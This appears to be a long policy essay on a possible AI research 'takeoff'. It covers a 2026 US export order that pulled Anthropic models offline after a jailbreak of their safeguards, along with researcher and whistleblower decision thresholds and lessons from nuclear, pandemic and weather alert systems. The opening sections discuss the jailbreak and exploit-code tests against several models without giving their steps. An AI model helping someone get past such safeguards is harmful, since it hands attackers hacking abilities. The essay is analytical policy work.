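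Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the models' risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was a job for another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic later reported that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of even the old safeguards, which had prompted the order. But this is Anthropic's account, which doesn't give the date of the centre's assessment, and strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

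Anthropic also repeated the Amazon test on other models. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of American export controls. The Amazon test was therefore good evidence that somebody could get past Fable's safeguards, but it did little to show that doing so gave attackers anything new.

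Officials could probably have run this comparison themselves in a few hours. It would not have shown whether someone could extend the technique to attacks that only Fable could carry out, and nobody could rule that out in a day. But specialists could have advised them on how likely that was. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the White House science office among those who joined the technical discussions, most of which took place after the models went offline.

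Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out retaliation as a motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article. The public evidence is consistent with retaliation, honest alarm, or both.

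### The case for acting fast and in secret

Officials had good reasons to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too good at hacking to release to the public. If Fable's safeguards failed, people all over the world would have had the same abilities. Knowledge of a jailbreak can spread within hours, and attackers would have learned from a public hearing where to look. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. That is a sensible reason for a temporary order, since a few weeks' protection could be valuable even if somebody eventually broke the safeguards.

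The government also tried persuasion first, and private letters are an ordinary tool of export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, although it had never sent one this broad.

These arguments justify hiding the technique from the public, but not withholding the government's reasoning from Anthropic, which needed to know what to fix, or from members of Congress, who could have received a classified briefing. They also don't explain why Lutnick set no condition for ending the order. Anthropic might have had to repair the safeguard, wait for the government to secure its own computers, or both. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick cited the company's progress and its safeguards, so the repair seems to have mattered most.

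A narrower order would have needed much less evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide shutdown does a net good of 20 if the jailbreak is dangerous and a net harm of 20 if it isn't. For an order to repair the safeguard within a week, the figures are 18 and 2. The shutdown is then better than doing nothing if the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous is above 50%, while the repair order needs only a probability above 10%. If both are available, the shutdown is the better choice only above 90%. But export law let Commerce require a licence, not order a repair, so it could threaten only the shutdown. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would allow the narrower order.

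### What the order cost and what came back

The order took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it within two days, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argued that it ended up hurting the people who protect computer systems. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to check their software for hidden connections to the models and to prepare for similar orders against other developers.

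The loss of trust may matter more. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators warned that customers and allies would avoid American models if the government could withdraw them without notice. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the order, though other news may have contributed. They also accepted that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, and wanted the government to be able to act quickly under published standards.

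Users got their access back within three weeks, which is quick for a government restriction. Investors' confidence is harder to measure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that lifting the order undid between half and three quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts for Anthropic, but this estimate comes from one forecaster's model rather than from measured losses.

The precedent remains and may change companies' behaviour without another order. On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to use if they ignore the government's voluntary review process. Some of this pressure could be useful. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Kessler called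 the restrictions a step toward objective standards, as Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. But until those standards exist, a company that receives a private request from an official has to guess what will happen if it refuses.

### A poor fit for a takeoff

The same kind of order would do much less against a takeoff. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology, so Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using both models for research. The company could have kept its best model internal, excluded its foreign researchers and continued the research. Excluding them would have slowed the work somewhat, because AI companies depend heavily on foreign talent, but it would also have removed some of the people best able to make the model safe.

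Officials would also find evidence of acceleration much harder to check at short notice. Anthropic could test the claim about Fable by giving the same task to other models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and still couldn't be sure of the cause. An official who first asked for such an assessment on the day of an emergency would have to decide without it.

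## When researchers should change their work or go public

Employees of an AI company can't order a halt, but they can respond to a possible takeoff in other ways, such as changing projects or going public. Changing projects affects hardly anyone else, while a public accusation may affect the whole industry and is hard to take back. A researcher may therefore have enough evidence to justify changing projects but not enough to justify calling a journalist.

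### Changing projects

Suppose a researcher is working on a slow theoretical project that will be useful only if a takeoff comes late or never. They could switch to work that matters most if a takeoff comes early, such as ways of supervising AI systems that do research. Suppose this work is five times as valuable in an early takeoff as the theory is without one, and that each is worth nothing in the other case. If p is the chance of an early takeoff, the expected value is 5p for the new work and 1 − p for the theory. Switching is better when 5p > 1 − p, or when p is above one in six (about 17%).

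The researcher should switch even if they put the chance of an early takeoff at only 20%, which would make the theory four times as likely to turn out to be the useful project.

The factor of five is an assumption. It could be realistic if few people do the new work and nobody will have time to do it once a takeoff starts. The threshold would be 33% with a factor of two and 9% with a factor of ten. The table keeps the factor at five and changes the other assumptions one at a time, except in the fourth row.

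| Assumption | Gain from switching in an early takeoff | Loss from switching otherwise | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| The theory is worth 1 in an early takeoff too | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The researcher is half as productive in the new field | 2.5 | 1 | 29% |
| Half as productive, and loses another 0.5 relearning the old field later | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38% |
| The new work is worth 0.5 without an early takeoff | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

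Lost expertise can more than double the threshold, so a specialist with 20 years in one field should want much better evidence than a graduate student who has just chosen a topic. In the last row, the threshold is only about half as high for work that is useful either way as for work that is useless without an early takeoff. A researcher can also try the new field for three months and go back, which limits the loss. But if retraining takes six months, someone who waits for proof may finish too late.

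For a researcher, a takeoff is early if it comes before their current project can produce useful results. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too soon to tell whether progress had sped up, because Claude Mythos was a single data point that an unusually large training run might explain. But Todd expected an intelligence explosion within three to four years even if progress stayed on trend, and within one to two if it had accelerated. On either forecast, anyone starting a five-year project had reason to reconsider, while someone with six months left could finish before the explosion. The evidence for acceleration has become stronger since then, because METR now estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

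Everyone in a field may hear such news at once, and too many may switch if each person ignores what the others will do. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 researchers already do work suited to an early takeoff, and an extra person is at first worth five times as much in that group as in the larger one. Suppose also that the value of adding someone to either group is inversely proportional to the group's size. If everybody puts the chance of an early takeoff at 30%, which is above the 17% threshold, all 90 of the others have reason to switch. But each move makes the next one less valuable. At 30%, switching breaks even when the multiple falls to about 2.3, which happens after about nine people have moved. If all 90 moved, nobody would be left to do the work that matters if the takeoff comes late.

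A researcher should find out who else is changing their work. The best people to switch first are those who would lose the least expertise by doing so, and a research director or funder can identify them more easily than any individual researcher can.

### What the law requires a whistleblower to believe

A researcher who raises a concern inside the company usually risks little more than an awkward meeting, and colleagues can check the claim against data the researcher hasn't seen. Even a 5% chance of a takeoff could justify raising it. A regulator can also check a claim in private, although an investigation takes time and the employer may find out who prompted it. A public warning reaches everyone before anybody has checked it, and if it includes research results, rival developers may use them to speed up their own work. Going public therefore normally requires much stronger evidence than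 raising a concern internally or with a regulator.

Whistleblower laws set a separate standard for what employees must believe to qualify for protection from retaliation, but meeting that standard doesn't make a disclosure wise.

| | Inside the company | To a regulator | To the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | Good faith to use the anonymous channel, but reasonable cause to believe for protection from retaliation | Reasonable cause to believe | No protection under this law |
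| European Union | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | The same | The same, plus an earlier report that failed or a good reason to skip that step |
| United Kingdom | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show danger or wrongdoing and that disclosure is in the public interest | Also a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | Also no personal gain, a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances, and a further condition such as exceptional seriousness |

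None of these standards is a number, and a belief can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

California's SB 53 protects people who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The text on FindLaw defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same minimum of deaths, injuries or damage. An employee who knows only that AI has doubled the speed of research would therefore have trouble meeting this standard, for the same reasons the Secretary of Commerce would. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI expects the high bar to discourage people from coming forward, because the harm a new kind of risk might do is so hard to estimate.

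SB 53 may not protect the people with the best evidence of acceleration. It protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. As LawAI points out, a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A researcher who makes models more capable, and notices that the models now do most of the work, could be unprotected on either reading. The provision also excludes contractors and outside evaluators.

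Such a researcher may do better to report a false statement. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the government. If a company publicly denied that AI had sped up its research while its internal figures showed that the pace had doubled, an employee could report the denial without showing that the speedup was dangerous. A court would still have to accept that a claim about research speed was a claim about catastrophic risk.

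If the company retaliates, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, according to the text on FindLaw. This helps the employee in court, but LawAI notes that the state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A cautious employee who uses the anonymous channel in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has followed the rules and still has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company discovers who they are.

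The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects whistleblowers, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and lets employees go straight to a regulator. Its main limitation is that it protects only reports of breaches of EU law or of conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Breaches of the EU's AI Act are covered, but a company can speed up its research without breaking any of the Act's rules.

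Under Article 15, an employee can normally go public only after reporting to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and receiving no appropriate response in time. The company has about three months to respond and the authority has three more, or six in justified cases. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, six months now produce roughly as much progress as a year used to, so an employee who reported first to the company and then to the authority could lose most of the time available. But Article 15 also allows an employee to go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger", for example because of a risk of irreversible damage. The exception for irreversible damage is consistent with the earlier argument about option value. Article 15 makes a similar exception where the authority might be colluding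 with the company or somebody might destroy the evidence.

British law suits a takeoff best in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker can report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the danger arises in another country. The standard rises with the size of the audience. A worker who tells the employer must reasonably believe that the information "tends to show" the danger, while one who tells a regulator must also reasonably believe that it is substantially true. A contract term is void insofar as it forbids a protected disclosure. These rules could help an employee in a London laboratory, but most frontier research happens in California.

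American federal law may not fill the gap soon. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have protected employees, contractors and former staff who told a manager, a regulator or Congress about conduct they reasonably believed to be a violation. Workers could not have signed these rights away, and those who won a case would have got their jobs back with double back pay. The sponsors left this section out of the bill they introduced in July. That bill would let any member of the public send the Commerce Department a confidential incident report, but it would not stop a company from dismissing an employee who did so. Even the dropped section covered only violations of federal law, so it would not have protected someone who reported a lawful but dangerous acceleration.

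### When ten people have the same evidence

The right threshold for going public also depends on how many other people could do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can act alone in a way that affects all the others. They show that if each member relies on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is good for the group, even if everyone means well. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

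Suppose no takeoff is under way and ten employees have seen alarming but misleading data. If each has an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 employees, it is over 99%. To keep the risk for a group of ten at 5%, each employee's chance would have to be about 0.5%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction. The winner may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first employee to go public is likely to be the one who most overestimates the danger.

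The 40% figure overstates the risk in a real company, because colleagues look at the same data and talk to each other, so their mistakes aren't independent. If all ten always made the same mistake, the figure would be 5%. Reporting to a regulator first also reduces the risk. If officials recognised nine out of ten mistaken reports and kept them private, each employee's chance of starting a false public alarm would fall to 0.5%, and the group's to about 5%, even if their mistakes were independent.

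Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, objects that history doesn't support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding this. The objection is serious for whistleblowing. A company's staff may share a wrong view because the company hired and pays them.

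The same arithmetic applies when the danger is real. If a takeoff is under way and fear leaves each of ten employees with only a 5% chance of speaking up, there is a 60% chance that nobody will. A rule that makes everybody more reluctant to speak up reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a real takeoff goes unreported.

An employee should work out why colleagues are silent before following their lead. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance of a takeoff, and nine colleagues with equally good access have said nothing. If people speak freely at the company, each colleague might have a 30% chance of raising the alarm in a takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise. The silence of all nine should then lower the employee's estimate to about 9%. If people are afraid to speak, the chances might be 4% and 2%, and the same silence should lower the estimate only to about 45%. Both results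 treat the colleagues' decisions as independent, which exaggerates the effect. A company that discourages criticism therefore makes it harder for both its own staff and outsiders to learn from its employees.

### What keeps people quiet

An employee who goes public may lose a salary, valuable shares and any chance of another job in the industry, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose that a warning would do others 9 units of good if a takeoff is happening and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. For society, the warning is worthwhile if the probability of a takeoff is above 10%. If the employee also expects to lose 3 units either way, the benefit of a correct warning falls to 6 and the harm from a false alarm rises to 4, so the employee's own threshold is 40%. An employee who puts the probability between 10% and 40% will therefore stay silent when the public would want to know. The best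 case for protecting whistleblowers is that it reduces this personal loss, which is a reason to protect them whether or not they are usually right.

Secrecy agreements make the loss larger. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a threat to the vested shares of people who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave up the practice after journalists reported it. The next month, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They wanted companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff go public if internal channels failed. Complaints like theirs contributed to SB 53, as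 Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* explains. The law doesn't protect the public disclosures they asked for.

### The letter of July 2026

By 2026 far more employees were willing to sign a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the statement as a request for tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

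They cited hardly any evidence, and the text includes no measurements. It states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that the effect on progress is hard to predict, and that there is "a real risk" of losing the ability to understand or control the results. Its timing probably helped, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts.

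The lack of evidence was reasonable for such a modest request. Little is lost by preparing tools if no takeoff comes, so somebody who thought the chance was only 5% could have signed in good conscience. Officials therefore can't infer from the signatures that more than a thousand insiders thought a takeoff was likely. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects comments that show how much the signatories differed. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow down, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. Geoff Penington, another OpenAI employee, wrote that he "used to wish it was easier to find big training wins" but now rather wished it was harder.

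The share of employees who signed at each company is also hard to interpret. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The employee totals come from LinkedIn and include many people who don't work on research. Anthropic's staff may have seen stronger evidence, but the company also attracts people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive signed.

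A joint letter reduces both problems that a lone whistleblower faces. More than a thousand signatories are unlikely to have all misread the data, and a company can't easily punish so many people. But the organisers needed wording that everyone could accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, called the result "softpedaling". He objected that the opening line calls a better future "not guaranteed", even though some experts think AI will probably destroy civilisation. He compared this to engineers promoting a bridge they think might collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was weak but thought a blunter letter would have lost too many signatures.

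Although *Pacing the Frontier* was mildly worded, almost a quarter of the signatories on a copy of the list from the first day were anonymous. There were 267 of them, alongside 867 who gave their names. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention online. But if so many people hide their names on a letter that their own chief executives or chief scientists signed, an employee with a more specific accusation has reason to worry.

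OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and politicians soon went further than its signatories had. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote to the frontier developers, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling the recent behaviour of AI models a "warning shot" and arguing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees' influence is impossible to separate from that of the break-in at Hugging Face, which had alarmed everyone at about the same time. The employees' clearest achievement was to show that people at rival companies would support the same request in public, which each company needed to know before it could expect others to slow down too.

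### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he left because he thought companies were developing AI irresponsibly, and he warned that some of the people building it think it could put human lives at risk this decade. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also accused the industry of failing to absorb the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

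Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic weeks before its shares went on sale. That is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is much weaker evidence of a takeoff. Anthropic had more than 5,500 employees. If each had a one-in-2,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in a year without a takeoff, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would do so. If a takeoff doubled everyone's chance of quitting this way, that figure would rise to 99.6%. An official who had put the probability of a takeoff at 20% should therefore raise it only to 21% on hearing that somebody had resigned with a public warning. Several such resignations in a month, or one that came with new measurements, would be more informative.

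Coxon's colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their support makes it less likely that Coxon was simply more pessimistic than everyone else at the company. It also shows that, at least at Anthropic in 2026, some senior people could criticise the race without resigning first. The colleagues who agreed with him still have access to the company's latest data, which he has lost, so they will be better able to tell if the danger grows or turns out to be smaller than he feared.

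## How nuclear, pandemic and weather warnings match evidence to action

When an AI researcher resigns with a warning, the people who hear it have no agreed way to respond. Other fields have agreed on responses in advance. If an American nuclear plant declares an emergency, its staff, county officials and nearby families all have different things to do, and much of this starts before anyone knows whether radiation will escape.

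### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines four emergency classes in its *Emergency Classification*. Each class has many triggers, and the examples in the table come from a methodology by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (NEI, 2012).

| Class | Radiation trigger | Barrier trigger | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
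| Unusual Event | Release above twice the plant's limit for an hour | None | Plant staff stand ready |
| Alert | Dose above 10 millirem outside the plant | Damage or threat to the fuel cladding or cooling system | Emergency staff are available, and authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Dose above 100 millirem | Damage or threat to any two barriers | Monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff go to their posts |
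| General Emergency | Dose above 1,000 millirem | Two barriers lost and the third lost or threatened | Authorities begin planned protection of the public |

The three barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. Federal guidelines call for protecting the public at doses of 1,000 millirem or more, so the dose triggers for the two middle classes are 1% and 10% of that level. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources, including medical scans.

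Barriers normally fail before much radiation escapes, so triggers based on barrier failure give more time to act. Some triggers come even earlier. For example, a plant at operating temperature must declare a Site Area Emergency if it loses all AC power for more than 15 minutes, even if nothing has leaked, because a long power cut is one of the more likely causes of core damage.

The Emergency Director, a member of the plant's staff, compares the readings with the triggers and declares the emergency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, the plant must be able to do this within 15 minutes of getting the readings, and to notify state and local agencies within another 15. Those agencies decide whether people should evacuate or stay indoors. Their sirens and other equipment should reach nearly everyone within about ten miles in roughly 15 more minutes. If officials decide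 at once, residents should hear about the danger within about 45 minutes of the first reading.

The plant must call the NRC after it calls the local agencies, and within an hour of the declaration, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. For an Alert or higher, it must also switch on a data link that lets the NRC see the plant's readings directly.

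The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the country's worst at a commercial reactor, shows why the deadlines matter. The trouble began at about 4 a.m., but the plant did not declare a general emergency until 7:24. Operators had misunderstood what was happening, partly because a light on the control panel suggested that a valve was closed when it had stuck open. The light registered only the electrical signal to close. Under today's guidance, staff should check a reading against related instruments or by direct observation, but the check must not delay the declaration. The rules also forbid plants to use the 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem to avoid declaring an emergency.

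A nuclear plant operator must agree on its triggers with state and local authorities and get the NRC's approval before they first apply, then review them with those authorities every year. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its own definition of automated AI research twice in 2026.

The triggers also change with experience. NEI (2024) dropped the Unusual Event for small releases because a plant's ordinary staff could handle them. It also dropped an Alert trigger that depended on samples of contaminated water, because collecting the samples and taking them to a laboratory could take hours, while the plant had 15 minutes to decide. Evidence of acceleration has the same problem, with a longer delay, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to reach a tentative estimate.

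Plants declare the lower emergency classes fairly often. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, reports that plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, but nothing more serious. Staff and local officials therefore get regular practice with real events that turn out to be harmless.

The Emergency Director can declare an emergency when a trigger is about to be met, or on judgement alone. When the condition that led to the declaration has ended, the plant lowers the emergency class or ends the emergency, and immediately tells the NRC. After a General Emergency, the plant goes straight to recovery, because the damage will remain after the danger has passed.

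### Pandemics

Before 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) tracked influenza in six phases. In phases 1 and 2, a virus circulated in animals. In phase 3, it infected people, but only in scattered cases or small clusters. In phase 4, it spread between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. In phase 5, it was spreading this way in at least two countries in one WHO region, and in phase 6, a pandemic, it had also reached a second region.

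These phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, and that caused trouble in 2009. On June 11, when WHO had counted almost 30,000 cases of a new H1N1 flu in 74 countries, it followed its own definition and declared phase 6. Some European governments' vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6, but most patients recovered without treatment. France ordered 94 million doses and used about 6 million.

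Critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to suit vaccine makers. Until that May, a WHO web page had described one as causing enormous numbers of deaths. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly condemned the waste of public money, and an investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that scientists who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had been paid by the drugs' manufacturers. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic, so outsiders couldn't check them for conflicts of interest.

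A review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing in 2011, but criticised the secrecy, the complexity of the phases and the lack of a consistent way to measure severity. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 estimate led by American government researchers put the true number at roughly 284,000, with an unusually large share of them under 65, so calling the declaration a false alarm goes too far. The declaration was accurate about spread, and the expensive mistake was tying a large vaccine order to a measure that left out severity. In 2013 WHO stopped linking its global phases to what each country should do, and told governments to assess their own risk.

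Since 2007 WHO has also been able to declare a public health emergency of international concern for any disease. This is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. Countries must report outbreaks on much weaker evidence. A country has to notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO mostly keeps the report from other countries until it declares an emergency, so an early report does less harm to the country that sends it.

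WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts. If the Director-General and the country can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still declare one after hearing the committee. The committee can't veto the decision either. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

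Covid-19 showed that governments may not act on even the strongest official warning. On January 30, 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency, the strongest warning available under the organization's rules. Many governments did little until March 11, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal meaning in those rules. An independent panel that reviewed the response later called February a lost month.

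In 2024 WHO's member states added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the amended text. The Director-General must find that a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
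- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The phrase "high risk" lets the Director-General act before hospitals fill up, though the text attaches no probability to it. The new level also depends on severity, which the old flu phases did not. But the amended article on the response gives WHO the same duties at both levels, such as helping countries get medicines and vaccines. WHO still can't order a country to close its schools or borders. The new level is therefore mainly a clearer signal, and it will help only if governments decide beforehand how they will respond.

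The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on September 19, 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*). The United States had rejected them two months earlier.

WHO's advice to countries during an emergency expires after three months unless the Director-General extends it, and it can't remain in force beyond the second annual assembly of member states after the declaration. The emergency ends when the Director-General decides, after consulting the affected countries, that it no longer meets the definition. The Covid-19 emergency lasted until May 2023.

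An epidemic can also fade in one country while it grows in the next, so a single global alert level can't guide both governments. In August 2026, WHO's advisers praised Uganda, which had found no new cases of a rare form of Ebola since July 16, but were gravely concerned about the disease's rapid spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

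### Weather

The US National Weather Service has three main kinds of alert. A watch means dangerous weather is possible but its timing or location is still uncertain. A warning means dangerous weather is happening, about to happen or very likely. An advisory covers weather that is likely but less dangerous, such as snow that makes driving difficult but doesn't close the roads.

Forecasters therefore issue a warning when they are more certain than they would be for a watch, and when they expect more harm than they would for an advisory. For winter storms, Weather Service forecasters issue a watch when there is roughly a 50% or greater chance of a storm that would justify a warning, and a warning or an advisory when they are about 80% sure.

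Specialists at the Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma issue tornado watches, typically several hours ahead and for an area half the size of Iowa. A local forecaster issues a warning after seeing rotation on radar or hearing from a trained spotter. The warning covers a much smaller area and usually lasts less than an hour. During a watch, emergency managers check their equipment and families follow the news. When a warning comes, local officials sound the sirens and people go to a basement or an inner room. Each warning has an expiry time, and the forecaster can cancel it sooner or issue a new one if the storm persists.

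The Weather Service's general definition of a warning calls for a high probability, but on average about three quarters of its tornado warnings have been false alarms. A typical warning therefore meant about a 25% chance of a tornado somewhere in the area. Forecasters must have issued some warnings at lower probabilities, which implies that they treat a missed tornado as more than three times as bad as a needless warning. That seems reasonable, since sheltering takes a few minutes and a tornado can kill people.

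Forecasters can wait until a winter storm is 80% likely before issuing a warning because waiting for better evidence loses little. A snowstorm usually takes a day or more to arrive, and the watch has already told people to prepare, whereas a tornado forecaster may have only ten minutes. The 80% threshold therefore doesn't have to mean that a needless warning is four times as bad as a missed storm, as the same formula would imply.

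### What false alarms do to the audience

False alarms still do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer lead times prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties just by issuing more or fewer warnings.

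Surveys only partly support the seemingly obvious explanation that people stop listening after false alarms. The sociologist Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they had little idea what their county's record was. Four later surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, found no link between a county's false-alarm record and whether people took shelter. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

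After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the Weather Service interviewed residents and found that most of them had not gone to shelter at the first siren. They looked outside, turned on the television or waited for another sign. Many were used to hearing sirens when nothing happened. The Weather Service then began adding labels to its warnings to distinguish the most destructive tornadoes from the rest.

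Giving people the probability may help too. In an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using computer advice that was sometimes wrong. Telling them the chance of freezing improved their decisions and led them to follow the advice more often, while slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to either.

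An AI warning system should not depend on people tolerating false alarms as they do with tornado sirens. Most people can forgive three unnecessary trips to the basement, but companies would lose years of work to three unnecessary slowdowns, and probably nobody would believe the fourth warning. A system could allow many false alarms at a level where a company is only asked to check its data, but very few at a level where it has to stop its research.

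### The colour-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). Officials considered how credible, specific and imminent the intelligence was, whether other sources supported it, and how bad an attack would be. These criteria were sensible, but the scale didn't tie changes in colour to observable events, and the public couldn't see the intelligence.

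The US national terrorism alert level never fell below yellow, the middle of the scale. By the end of 2003 the government had raised it to orange five times. In March 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that the extra security was costing cities $70 million a week. The government told ordinary people only to be vigilant, and they could hardly become more or less so each time the colour changed. It raised the level for air travel in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, and kept it at orange or above until it abandoned the scale in April 2011.

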